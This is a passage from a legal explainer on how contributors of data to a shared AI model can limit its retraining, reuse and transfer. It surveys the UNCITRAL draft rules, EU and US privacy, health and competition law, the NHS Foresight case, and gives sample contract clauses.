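If the model passes the test for derived data, A may give the weights to others. If it fails, A loses the permission in article 10, and C can argue that handing over the weights amounts to handing over C's data, which article 9 forbids. That argument is convincing when the data can be recovered from the model, but less so when the model merely competes with the data, because A can say that the weights are neither derived data nor the original. Whether the model passes or fails, A may keep it and train it further for its own purposes, since article 9 allows any lawful use. The test therefore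 makes little difference to a contributor who mainly worries about what A itself will do next.

### Functional data and federated updates

Article 2 excludes data, such as software, whose main purpose is to deliver particular functionalities when processed. Finished weights fit this description, because a computer runs them to produce predictions. If A licensed the model to a buyer, the rules probably would not cover that contract.

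The exclusion should not affect a contract under which C supplies scans, because scans are not functional data. The explanatory note describes the exclusion as covering transactions in functional data, and C's transaction was in scans. Despite this, A might argue that article 10 cannot apply to weights, because "these provisions" do not apply to functional data at all. A would gain little from the argument. Without article 10, A would have no express permission to pass the weights on, although nothing in the draft would forbid it unless the weights amounted to C's original data.

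Federated learning is a harder case because the weights that C sends back in federated averaging are themselves a working model. If they count as functional data, C's contract could fall outside the draft, and ordinary contract law would apply instead. C would lose the ban on passing its data to third parties, but the permission for any lawful use would no longer apply either. C could argue that its updates are not functional data, because they serve to improve the shared model and nobody runs them separately.

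There is also some doubt about whether giving access to data for training counts as providing it. At informal consultations in June 2026, participants discussed a news publisher that lets a software vendor use its published content to develop an AI model. According to UNCITRAL, one suggestion was that this involves no "provision" of data, and that including it would logically mean including all contracts for data processing services. The secretariat has proposed looking instead at whether supplying data is the preponderant part of the provider's obligations. A member of a pool would easily meet that test, but a federated contributor, which also runs the training on its own machines, might look more like a supplier of services.

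### The gap on remedies

Even if C proves a breach, Article 12 leaves the consequences largely to national law, and the few rules it adds help A more than C. A may demand delivery in accordance with national law if C fails to deliver data, but C has no matching right to make A stop using the data for a forbidden purpose. UNCITRAL's secretariat lists such a right only as something delegates may wish to consider.

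If national law entitles C to get its data back, A can comply by erasing the data from the systems A controls, as long as C can still use its own copy. The February text does not mention derived data here, so A could delete C's records and keep the trained model. Delegates discussed erasure in March, including erasure of derived data. ICLRC describes remedies as the main focus of that session and reports an attempt to list them, but no agreed list.

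Unlike returning faulty goods, returning data may leave the recipient with a copy and everything it learned from the data. But a full right to erase derived data would let one departing member destroy a model that the others paid for.

The draft has no legal force yet. According to the portal eTrade for all, the UNCITRAL Commission reviewed progress on electronic commerce at its summer 2026 session. The group drafting the rules was due to meet again in Vienna from 5 to 9 October with a revised text. The group's papers included proposals to narrow or widen the scope and to merge the article on passive provision into the rest. Even if the group agrees on a text, the Commission still has to adopt it. UNCITRAL's *Work programme of the Commission* (2026) schedules the next Commission session for 2027 and treats the data contracts project as unfinished.

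### The ALI-ELI Principles

The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's joint *Principles for a Data Economy* are more favorable to contributors. They are recommendations to lawmakers, courts and people who draft contracts. UNCITRAL's drafters used them as a reference but did not copy all their default rules.

The Principles have a separate rule for data pools. Unless the members agree otherwise, each may use pooled data, and data derived from it, only for purposes the members have agreed on or that it could reasonably expect the others to accept, or when the law requires the use. A bank that pooled data to detect fraud could therefore object to the data being used for a credit-scoring model, even if no clause in the contract forbade it. Under UNCITRAL's text, the bank would have to show that the members had agreed on a limit.

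They also address "co-generated" data, which several parties helped to produce. A party that helped generate the data could require whoever controls it to stop a particular use if two conditions are met. The use must cause the party significant harm, or be likely to, and its purpose must be inconsistent with the way the party contributed, for example because someone persuaded the party to contribute for an entirely different purpose. This is close to the remedy missing from the UNCITRAL draft. But it is only a recommendation, so C can't enforce it as law, and a court may decline to follow it.

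### The EU Data Act

The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, is binding, but its main rules are narrower, covering data from connected products such as tractors, cars and networked medical scanners. Users can obtain the data their products generate and have it sent to a third party. Neither the user nor the third party may use the data to develop a connected product that competes with the one it came from.

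The ban protects manufacturers more than contributors to AI models. If a scanner company shares machine data under the Act, a rival can use it to offer a competing service but not to build a competing scanner. A stand-alone model is more likely to be software or a service than a connected product. A could therefore probably train a rival diagnostic model on the data without breaching this rule, but would face a problem if it built the model into a competing scanner.

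Another provision of the Act can be more useful to a contributor that uses connected products, because the company holding a product's non-personal data may use it only on the basis of a contract with the user. A farm whose tractors send soil readings to the manufacturer can therefore ask what the contract allows before the manufacturer trains a model on the readings. The Act also makes certain unfair terms on data use unenforceable if one business imposed them on another, but this doesn't help the weaker party when the contract has no term to challenge. The EU database right does not apply to data that connected products generate, so a contributor can't rely on it for such data.

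The Act is stricter on misuse than UNCITRAL's draft. If a third party uses shared data for an unauthorised purpose, the company that supplied the data can demand its erasure. Subject to conditions on harm and proportionality, the company can also require the third party to stop using goods, services and derived data based on what the third party learned from it. This might cover a model, but only if the model's owner received the data under the Act's sharing rules. Members of an ordinary voluntary pool would have to write a similar right into their own agreement.

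## Using privacy, research, procurement and competition rules against a new purpose

Some limits on training apply regardless of what the members agreed. Even if C's contract lets A use patient records for "any purpose", data protection law may forbid A from using them to build an insurance model. But lawmakers wrote most of these rules to protect patients, taxpayers or customers, not contributors. C often has to persuade someone else to act, and several of the rules stop applying once the data is anonymous.

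| Rule | What it can stop | Who can enforce it | What falls outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR purpose limitation | Using personal data for an incompatible purpose | People in the data, non-profits acting for them, data protection authorities | Anonymous data |
| European Health Data Space | Using health data beyond an official permit | The national bodies that issue permits | Data obtained by another route |
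| HIPAA, the US health privacy law | A service provider's own use of patient data | The federal health department, state attorneys general | De-identified data |
| Rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Sharing or keeping generative models trained on restricted genomic data | NIH | Data from other sources |
| US procurement memo M-25-22 | Training commercial AI on non-public agency data | The agency, through its contract | Uses the agency consents to |
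| Competition law | Rivals coordinating through shared data or a shared model | Competition authorities, injured customers | Data that reveals little about rivals' current conduct |

### The compatibility test

Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. New purposes are not banned as such, so A has to work out whether the one it has in mind is compatible:

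1. Check whether the data is personal. If it is anonymous, the test does not apply.
2. Establish the original purpose. The hospital's privacy notice to its patients matters here, and may be narrower than the agreement between the members.
3. Look for consent or a specific law. If the patients have consented to the new purpose, or a law serving certain public interests authorises it, A can skip the remaining steps.
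4. Check whether the new purpose is scientific research. The GDPR treats research as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place.
5. Otherwise, weigh five factors: the link between the purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, its sensitivity, the consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption.

Suppose several banks pooled transactions to detect fraud, and one of them, A, now wants to use the data to score loan applicants. The two purposes are only weakly linked, because credit scoring mostly judges honest customers. People expect their bank to look out for fraud, but few would expect a rival bank to use their payments to decide who gets a loan. Payments can also reveal illness or political donations, and customers may be refused loans as a result of the new use. Replacing names with codes would strengthen A's case a little, but probably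 not enough. Retraining the fraud detector after criminals change their methods would be much easier to justify.

Step 4 gives an owner the most scope to justify a new purpose. The GDPR's idea of research is broad enough to include privately funded work, so a contributor can't count on purpose limitation to stop a university, or even a company laboratory, that is doing real research. Even if the new purpose passes the test, A normally has to tell people about it before it starts, and health data also needs one of the GDPR's special exceptions. The UK rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept the five factors.

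C can report A to an authority, but it can't complain as a victim because that right belongs to the patients the data describes, who can also sue. In 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that member states may let competitors sue over GDPR breaches under unfair competition law, which could help a contributor that competes with the owner. C has more power before it sends any data, because it needs a lawful basis for sharing the data and can refuse to share it for an incompatible purpose.

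### Joint controllers

A controller is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Members that decide this together are joint controllers, even if some never see the others' records. They must agree who performs which duties and make the essence of that agreement available to the people whose data they process. A patient can exercise their rights against any of them. If several are responsible for the same harm, each may have to pay the full compensation, and can then recover the others' shares.

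Joint responsibility covers only what the members decided together. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that a clothing retailer with Facebook's "Like" button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By the same reasoning, C would share responsibility for the agreed tumour model, but probably not for an insurance model that A built without telling C. A would have to justify the insurance model alone. C's position would be worse if it knew about that model and kept sending data.

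Under the GDPR, a contractor that only follows the members' instructions is a processor. If it starts training its own product on the data, it counts as a controller for that use.

### The NHS Foresight case

Thousands of general practitioners (GPs) in England contributed to an AI model without knowing it. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, GPs faced intense demand for patient data. The chairs of the joint IT committee of their two main bodies, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), asked the national data body NHS Digital for a temporary central solution. The BMA and RCGP backed the resulting plan on 15 April 2020. NHS England's *Transparency notice GPES data for pandemic planning and research COVID-19* limits the data collection to Covid-19 purposes.

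NHS England later took over NHS Digital. According to the government guidance *NHS England’s protection of patient data*, it became the controller of the personal data that NHS Digital had controlled. GP practices remained controllers of their own records, but NHS England now had a copy and decided how it was used.

On 7 May, NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025) announced a national pilot of Foresight, a model that predicts the next event in a patient's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. The research centre had helped to develop an earlier version in two hospital trusts. Researchers at University College London and King's College London were training the national version inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a closed platform for approved researchers. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10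 billion events, such as admissions, diagnoses and prescriptions, between November 2018 and December 2023.

The researchers wanted national data because smaller datasets often leave out minority groups and people with rare diseases. They hoped to identify groups at high risk early enough to prevent illness. NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* said the model was restricted to Covid-related research but that the team was exploring how to expand its scope responsibly.

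The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said they had not known that GP data collected for Covid-19 research was being used to train the model. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, objected on behalf of GPs "as data controllers" and wanted to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that the joint committee asked NHS England to stop processing the data as a precaution and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

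In early June 2025 NHS England agreed to pause the project while its own data protection officer reviewed it. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England also defended the project, saying it had a data sharing agreement with the research consortium, which an advisory group of GP representatives had reviewed. It said that only approved researchers had worked with the data, and that results could leave the platform only after NHS staff had checked that they identified nobody.

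The campaign group medConfidential disputed this in a complaint that July. Its *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025) alleges that Foresight never went before the GP advisory group. Both accounts may be accurate. Minutes cited in the complaint show that the group discussed the consortium's application in June 2020 and July 2021, but Foresight did not begin until 2023. The consortium had approval for an umbrella project on cardiovascular disease and Covid-19. According to the complaint, Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity whose data science centre brought the consortium together, then approved individual projects itself. GP representatives could therefore have reviewed the agreement without hearing about a generative model.

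NHS England has since ended that approval process, according to medConfidential's reading of official minutes from 5 June 2025. A week later, its independent data advisers reviewed the projects that HDR UK had approved but that hadn't yet started, and declined to support most of them. This suggests the problem went beyond one AI model, although it doesn't show that Foresight broke the law.

The parties also disagreed about whether the data was anonymous. The technology secretary called it "anonymised" in the press release. medConfidential argues that it was still personal, because NHS England had replaced names, addresses, dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code but left each person's medical events linked together. A woman who has given birth three times may be the only person in England who gave birth on those three dates, so someone who knows the dates could find the rest of her medical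 history. Keeping the data on a secure platform makes this less likely, but coded data is still personal data for an organisation that can link it back to patients. The complaint also alleges that the researchers never assessed how to show that the finished model contained no personal data.

The best defence of the project is that its purpose did not change, because the pilot was Covid-related research. The case study describes the aim as predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic" and lists uses beyond Covid-19 only as a future step. The GPs' best reply is that a model trained on more than 40,000 types of medical event is a general predictor, whatever its first research question. If the purpose did change, the research presumption might still protect the project under data protection law, but it would not excuse a breach of the Covid-only conditions attached to the data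 or of doctors' duty of confidentiality.

Those conditions turned out to be changeable. In October 2025 Pulse reported in *Government poised to allow GP patient data access beyond ‘pandemic only’ scope* that the health secretary was preparing a Direction, a binding instruction to NHS England, to allow other uses of the pandemic dataset. The government said the Direction would cover only people who had explicitly agreed to share their data for research. The BMA argued that this was a new flow of data for a new purpose and that practices should have to agree to it. The Direction followed in 2026. medConfidential complains in *Moving Parts* (2026) that the Direction's specification is much wider than its stated purpose and that GPs were told to take "no action". Foresight used records without asking each patient, so a rule limited to patients who have consented does not obviously cover it.

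As far as public accounts show, Foresight has not resumed. The same medConfidential paper described it in March 2026 as still suspended on NHS England's servers. In August, Foresight's researchers published a preprint. In *The Adolescent Health Study*, medConfidential claims that this contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO about its role in granting access. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), medConfidential adds that the preprint contains no results from the secure platform, because the team had not requested clearance for any before the pause, and that the investigation report does not seem to be public. These descriptions come from a hostile critic, and the ICO has disclosed little. *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in the ICO's log of information requests, shows only that someone asked for its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight and received part of it.

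The GPs won a pause within a month of the announcement, even though NHS England controlled the copy. The trained model remained in place, and the pause probably came more because NHS England needed doctors' cooperation than because of any legal veto. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) notes that each practice is still the controller of its patients' records, but describes a proposal to shift control from clinicians to politicians, which could further weaken the GPs' position.

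A regional study shows that asking contributors is feasible even with millions of records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) evaluated AI reviews of medication using the coded records of 2,125,549 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The organisers informed the data controllers, which could withdraw their patient populations, and the researchers' access ended after five months. Objections were easier to honour because the study tested models instead of training one on the records.

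### When a model was trained unlawfully

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* addresses whether A can keep using a model that it trained in breach of data protection law, and distinguishes three situations.

If A uses a model that still contains personal data, authorities have to decide case by case how far the unlawful training affects that use, considering whether training and use are separate purposes. If A relies on its legitimate interests to justify that use, the unlawful training counts against A.

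If A passes such a model to a hospital, the hospital has to make its own appropriate assessment of whether A trained it lawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. C can warn a prospective buyer about the problem in writing, and the buyer would then find it hard to argue that it had no reason to investigate.

If A makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to the model itself, and the unlawful training does not make later uses unlawful. The GDPR still covers new personal data that users enter. Making the model anonymous is the most important way for an owner to avoid the GDPR's limits on its use. A could train on C's patient records for a forbidden purpose, prove that nobody can extract a patient's data from the weights, and keep much of the commercial benefit. The original training remains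 a breach, and authorities can fine A or, in some cases, order deletion. A must also be able to prove that the model is anonymous, so C should ask for the evidence. Foresight might have met the standard if its developers had tested the model thoroughly, although the records they trained it on would still have been personal.

### The proposed EU changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Several would favour model owners:

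- Data would not be personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the people in it. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify them.
- Developing and operating AI could count as a legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and a balancing of interests.
- Developers could process leftover sensitive data in a training set or model under certain conditions, if they had tried to avoid collecting it and removing it would take disproportionate effort.
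- Further processing for research would be compatible without a check of the five factors, and the definition of research would expressly allow commercial aims.

The first change would matter most if A plans to sell the weights, because the EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 take likely recipients into account. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, because it would considerably narrow the concept of personal data.

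The proposal does not change anyone's rights unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt it. They are handling the package's changes to the EU's AI Act in a separate law, so news that an "omnibus" has passed may not mean the GDPR has changed. A contributor signing now should write the current level of protection into its contract, because the legal definition may change during a ten-year project.

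### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation gives researchers and companies a common route to health records across the EU. It entered into force in March 2025, but its rules on secondary use, meaning use for purposes other than a patient's own care, apply from March 2029. For some categories, including genomic and clinical trial data, they apply from March 2031.

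An applicant asks a national health data access body for a permit. Permitted purposes include health policy, statistics, teaching and scientific research, which expressly includes training and testing algorithms. The regulation forbids using the data to make decisions that harm people, to set insurance or credit terms, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. An insurance model built from C's scans would therefore be unlawful under the regulation even if A called it research.

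A permit names the purpose, and a user who wants to train for a different purpose needs new permission. Permits can last up to ten years, with one extension. The user works in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data, so a model trained there could leave only if it counted as non-personal data. Access bodies can revoke permits, and the largest fines for misuse reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

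This regime gives hospitals less choice than a private consortium does. A hospital that holds data in a covered category generally has to supply it when the access body grants a permit, even if it objects to the project. The hospital can identify trade secrets and intellectual property, which the access body must then protect, or refuse access if protective measures would not be enough. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, although member states may override an opt-out for certain public-interest uses. An opt-out doesn't affect permits already issued, so a patient who objects after training has begun cannot stop that project.

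### Health, genomic and government data in the United States

The US has no general equivalent of purpose limitation. Protection depends on who holds the data and how they obtained it.

HIPAA governs hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them, called "business associates". Suppose C is a hospital and A is a software company that hosts its scans. A may use the scans only as its contract with C allows or the law requires, and the contract generally cannot permit a use that would be unlawful for C. An exception covers A's own management and administration, but it is a weak basis for training a product to sell to others.

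HIPAA's protection ends once the data is de-identified, and A may then train any model on it unless a contract or another law forbids this. A can de-identify the data by deleting 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, full dates and telephone numbers, as long as it does not know that the rest could identify someone. It can also have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. But A needs C's permission to de-identify the data for its own use. This permission is often in a routine clause of the service contract, so a hospital that wants to limit training can check for it there.

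Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, a patient of the University of Chicago's hospital used other legal claims to challenge the transfer of supposedly de-identified records to Google for research on predictive models. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2023 because he had not shown a concrete injury.

NIH is stricter about genomic data in its controlled-access repositories. In a 2025 notice, it warned that generative models could leak their training data. Researchers may develop such a model within their approved project, but may not share it with people outside that approval or keep it after the project ends. They may not exempt a model by deciding for themselves that it is anonymous. Contributors to these repositories benefit from the rule, but only NIH can enforce it, for instance by withdrawing access. The notice does not protect a hospital that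 sends the same sequences directly to a company.

The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memo M-25-22 requires federal agencies to include a permanent training ban in their AI contracts. Suppliers may not use non-public agency data, or outputs produced from it, to further train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent, even after the contract ends. The requirement applies to procurements that began in October 2025 or later and to renewals of older contracts.

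The wording leaves gaps. A supplier might argue that a model it uses only internally is not "commercially available". The memo also excludes national security systems, so an allied ministry that contributes to a US military model can't assume the memo applies. An agency asked for consent should find out which model the supplier wants to train and who its other customers are, because agreeing once could put the agency's data into a product sold worldwide.

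### Competition law and shared models

Competition law can restrict the original data pool as well as its use for a new purpose. Rivals are supposed to set prices and plan output independently. If they exchange confidential information about either, each can predict what the others will do, and prices may rise even if they never agree on a price. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can both apply to such exchanges.

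A model can carry the information even if no rival sees another's records. That was the US Justice Department's concern about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a lawsuit filed in August 2024, it alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, and that the software used this data to help them align their prices. RealPage denied wrongdoing. The settlement that the department proposed in November 2025 treats training and everyday operation separately:

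- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use competitors' non-public data.
- Non-public data used to train the models must be at least 12 months old, and must not come from active leases.
- The models may not measure geographic effects more finely than at state level.

RealPage also had to accept a court-appointed monitor and remove or redesign features that had limited price cuts. The age limit makes the model less informative about rivals' current prices. The geographic limit stops it from learning the going rate in one neighbourhood from a handful of landlords. The terms bind only RealPage, but they are a useful benchmark for other projects because they cover both the model's training data and its outputs.

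Federated learning would not solve this problem. If five banks kept their loan records on their own systems but trained a shared model to recommend interest rates, the model's recommendations could still reveal information about each bank's pricing. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates without changing the recommendations. Fraud detection is much safer, because a bank can learn little about its rivals' prices from how criminals behave. Drug companies also have a good case for pooling toxicity measurements, particularly if this leads to safer medicines, but they should exclude data that reveals which drugs each company is developing.

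These differences give C an argument when A proposes a new purpose. If A wants to turn the fraud detector into a pricing tool, C can object that the change would expose every member to an investigation, which gives the other banks a reason to listen. Under EU law, an agreement that breaks the competition rules is void, so A could not enforce a clause requiring C to supply data for the tool.

If C raises the issue late, it may already be a party to the unlawful arrangement. After suing RealPage, the Justice Department added several of the company's landlord customers to the lawsuit. In the EU, a company that stays silent at a meeting where rivals share pricing plans can be liable unless it publicly distances itself from them or reports them to the authorities. C should therefore object in writing and stop sending data for the pricing tool as soon as A proposes it.

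## Writing contract terms that cover retraining, derived models and exit

A contract can fill most of the gaps in the general law, but only if its terms cover C's contribution to the weights and to whatever A makes from them. Consortium agreements have no standard terms for this, so members have to write their own. Goodwin's *Proprietary Data and Specialist AI* (2026), a law firm's review of deals in the life sciences, finds no established answers on who owns the improvements in projects such as Lilly's TuneLab, or on what rights a partner keeps if changes in the model can be traced to that partner's data.

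In the sample clauses below, hospital C contributes scans to a tumour detector, and all five members sign one agreement. If C signed only with A, it would normally have no contractual claim against B, D or E, even if they also held the weights. A lawyer would have to adapt the clauses to the governing law.

C can limit the model's use without owning it. The Japan Patent Office's *利用契約書（AI）*, an annotated model contract for AI services, describes how talks stall when both sides insist on ownership, the company because it supplied data and paid a fee, and the developer because it supplied skill. It proposes settling ownership and conditions of use separately, an approach taken from *AI・データの利用に関する契約ガイドライン* (2018), the contract guidelines on AI and data by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). C can therefore accept A as owner and focus on negotiating what A may do with the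 model.

### Definitions

METI warns that people use "trained model" to mean different things. Some mean only the weights, some mean the program that runs them, and some include the training data. *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing* (Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim, 2022), written for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), advises against borrowing "derivative works" from copyright law, because copyright may not cover the data at all. It suggests separate definitions for the original data, processed data, the untrained model and the trained model. C needs a few more definitions.

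| Term | Sample definition | What A could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed Data | The records in Schedule 1 and every copy, extract or converted version of them | Keep a cleaned or relabelled version |
| Updates | All weights, gradients and other values that C computes from the Contributed Data for the project | Argue that terms on "data" do not cover federated learning |
| Shared Model | The model in Schedule 2, including its weights, at every stage of training | Use a version saved halfway through training |
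| Derived Model | Any model that starts from, or incorporates, weights of the Shared Model or of another Derived Model | Train the model further and call the result new |
| Distilled Model | Any model that learns from the outputs of the Shared Model, a Derived Model or another Distilled Model | Copy the model's abilities without its weights |
| Synthetic Data | Artificial records that any of these models generates | Train on the artificial records instead of C's |
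| Covered Model | All of the models above, and any other model that learns from Contributed Data, Updates or Synthetic Data | Train a different design from scratch on C's scans |

These definitions depend on how a model was made, not on its characteristics. An owner could fairly object that they cover too much. If A once used the shared model to label a few hundred images for another product, that product and all its successors would become Covered Models. The parties could exempt models in which the shared model's outputs make up less than an agreed share of the training data, or stop covering successors after a number of years. C should then insist that A prove the exemption applies, because only A has the records.

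### Why terms on the shared model may not reach later models

METI's guidelines call derived models "reused models" and note that the treatment of reused and distilled models often causes problems in practice. The guidelines date from 2018, but Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix* (2025) still presents them as a reference for data contracts.

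The Japanese law firm STORIA Law explains the difficulty in *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, its commentary on the guidelines. Even if a contract settles who owns the trained model and how each party may use it, those terms may not be binding for a reused or distilled model. Further training changes the weights, so the new file looks completely different from the old one. A distilled model can also have a different structure.

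Suppose the agreement says only that "A may use the Trained Model for tumour detection", and A trains the model further on insurance claims. The weight that was 0.32 changes to 0.27, and millions of others change too. A then argues that the Trained Model is still on its server, used only for tumours, and that the insurance model is a different model. If A had distilled the model instead, the new one might have a tenth as many weights, so C could not even compare the two files weight by weight.

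Property law is unlikely to help C. STORIA Law argues that neither patent nor copyright protects the weights under Japanese law, because a program generates them automatically and without creativity. Unless they qualify as a trade secret or fall into a similar category, only a contract determines who may use them.

STORIA Law suggests two responses. The first is an express ban on reverse engineering, derivative models and distillation, as in article 19 of METI's model development agreement. The second is to restrict, for a fixed period or scope, any business that uses a model with the same or a similar function. The second is easier to enforce, since C would only have to show what A's new product does, not how A made it. But it would stop A from building an insurance model even on independent data, and STORIA Law warns that it could conflict with Japan's Antimonopoly Act. The Japan Patent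 Office advises start-ups that accept a non-compete duty to keep it as short as possible and limit it to named competitors.

A complete ban on derived models is often stricter than C needs. It would prevent A from adapting the tumour detector to a new scanner, for example. The definitions above let the parties allow some derived models and still apply the agreement's limits to them.

### Permitted purpose and field of use

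C needs one permission for its data and another for the models. Microsoft's *Data Use Agreement for Open AI Model Development*, an annotated template for one data provider and one developer, limits only the data permission. The developer may use the data solely to train the model named in an attachment, so it may not retrain a different model on the data. But the agreement does not restrict how the trained model is used.

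> *Purpose.* A may use the Contributed Data and Updates only to train the Shared Model to detect tumours on CT scans. A may use a Covered Model only to help healthcare providers diagnose patients. A may not use a Covered Model for insurance, employment or policing.

The first sentence sets the task, and the second sets the field of use, meaning the market or activity in which A may use the result. "Healthcare" would be too wide a field because it could include deciding which treatments an insurer pays for. The list of forbidden uses is a safeguard in case a court interprets the permission broadly.

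A narrow purpose has a cost. Models lose accuracy when the data they process changes, for instance because hospitals buy new scanners, and the Japan Patent Office treats further training as part of keeping such a service usable. C can allow this without allowing new products:

> *Maintenance Training* means training that corrects faults, security weaknesses or a loss of accuracy in the Shared Model, and that adds no task, field of use or class of recipient.

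If C were a drug company, it would also need terms on outputs. Goodwin points out that the most valuable intellectual property in these collaborations often lies in the drug candidates the model helps find. The agreement should cover who may patent and sell them, and whether anyone may use the outputs to train a competing model.

### Consent to new training, and the owner's objections

The most protective rule for C would require A to get consent before every training run. A has good reasons to refuse this rule. A pays for the computers and engineers, and may be liable if the model fails. One member could block a correction that the others' patients need, as can happen when co-owners must all agree. A member could also withhold consent to a harmless update to extract a payment.

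The Japan Patent Office sets out the owner's case in an imagined negotiation. A start-up and a manufacturer of rehabilitation equipment have jointly developed a model that detects falls and wandering in care homes. The manufacturer wants exclusive use of the model because it supplied data and know-how, and it wants the start-up to use its video only for the manufacturer's own service. The start-up replies that it would have to offer every other data provider the same deal. It would then have to maintain a separate model for each customer and charge more, and each model would be trained on less data and adapt more slowly when conditions change. Building the system for this would take at least six months, and the manufacturer has already announced its launch date.

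The manufacturer concedes both points. The start-up may serve other customers and use the video for further training without restriction, but may not pass on the video itself. In return, the manufacturer gets a discount. The example describes the economics fairly, but it assumes a commercial customer who cares mainly about price. A hospital that objects to insurance uses on behalf of its patients gains little from a cheaper subscription. The Japan Patent Office itself accepts exclusivity in some cases, such as in a niche market that one company dominates, or for a short period in return for a large payment.

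### Compromises short of a veto

Members can match C's power to the size of the change:

| Planned training | What A must do | What C may do |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Record it | Have an auditor check the record |
| New task in the same field, such as measuring tumours | Give 60 days' notice | Withdraw future data and freeze the version that contains its contribution |
| New field of use, such as drug research | Obtain C's consent | Refuse, or agree on conditions and payment |

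> *New training.* A may carry out Maintenance Training without consent. A shall give C 60 days' written notice before training a Covered Model for a new task, stating the task, the data and the intended users. A shall not train a Covered Model for a new field of use without C's written consent.

A majority vote would be simpler, but it could override C's objection, as in a consortium. Majority voting is better suited to maintenance schedules and technical standards. Tiedrich and colleagues describe another Microsoft template, for data that several parties share. In it, the parties set up a governance committee and specify how it makes decisions, how it admits or removes contributors, and what happens if the arrangement dissolves.

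**Frozen versions.** A frozen version is a copy of the model that members may keep using but nobody may train further, except for urgent repairs. If C objects to tumour measurement, A could freeze the existing detector and build the new tool from a version saved before C joined. This works only if A saved one, so the agreement should require A to save a version before C sends its first update. B, D and E keep a working detector, although its accuracy will decline as equipment changes. A loses the benefit of C's data in the new tool and must maintain two models.

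**Withdrawal of future data.** C stops sending records or updates, and A keeps the data it already has but can use it only for the original purpose. A gives up little by accepting this term. The term gives C real influence only while A still needs new data, for instance to keep up with new scanners or new types of fraud. It doesn't help a drug company that has already handed over a finished set of measurements, because the company has no more data to withhold.

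**Payment.** In the Japan Patent Office's contract, for three years the manufacturer pays 10% less than the lowest price charged to comparable customers in the care sector. The commentary suggests that the discount could shrink over time as other companies' data comes to matter more. It warns against promising each contributor a fixed share of revenue. At 5% each, four contributors would take 20% of revenue and twenty would take all of it.

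A pool avoids this problem because A sets aside one percentage for everybody. The Japan Patent Office considers a rate below a few percent appropriate in many cases. It prefers to divide the pool by how much each data provider uses the model, because comparing the value of different data is difficult. Suppose A earns €2 million from a new product and puts 2%, or €40,000, into a pool for B, C, D and E. If the pool were divided by number of records, C would receive a quarter, or €10,000. If it were divided by use and C made 5% of the four members' queries, C would receive €2,000. A small hospital with rare and valuable scans does badly when the pool is divided by use, so it should ask for a fixed minimum.

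### Onward transfer

If A may hand the weights to a partner, C's limits on A will not bind the partner. C can forbid transfers, or allow them on condition that each recipient makes a promise directly to C:

> *Transfer.* A shall not give the weights of a Covered Model to anyone outside the project without C's written consent. Before any transfer, the recipient shall sign an undertaking, which C can enforce, to observe this agreement's limits on purpose, training and transfer.

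The same duty should apply to B, D and E if they receive the weights. A also needs terms for customers who only send queries. Article 11 of the Japan Patent Office's contract forbids the customer from distilling the model, but it does not bind the provider. C needs terms that also forbid A from distilling the model and require A to include a ban on distillation in every customer contract.

Where possible, C should ask A to offer the model as an online service instead of handing out copies. The Japan Patent Office notes that supplying the code always risks unauthorised copying, leaks and use for other purposes, while a provider that runs the service itself can see how customers use it.

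Contract terms cannot bind anyone who has not agreed to them. If D leaks the weights and a company in another country downloads them, C can sue D for breach of contract but has no contract with the company. Trade secret law might help if the company knew about the leak. C may have no recourse at all against a buyer who distilled the model before anyone noticed the leak.

Microsoft's template rules out this kind of control because it requires the developer to publish the trained model under an open-source licence. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which the template adopts, a licence cannot exclude fields of use, so A could not publish the detector under such a licence and ban insurers from using it. Open publication is reasonable for contributors who want everyone to benefit, but a hospital that joined for one purpose would do better to strike out the publication clause. Microsoft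 accepts in its commentary that parties may prefer to limit the model's availability.

### Retention

A short retention period prevents A from retraining on the raw records later, but A may need some of them to investigate a missed tumour or answer a regulator. A sealed copy with limited access can serve both interests:

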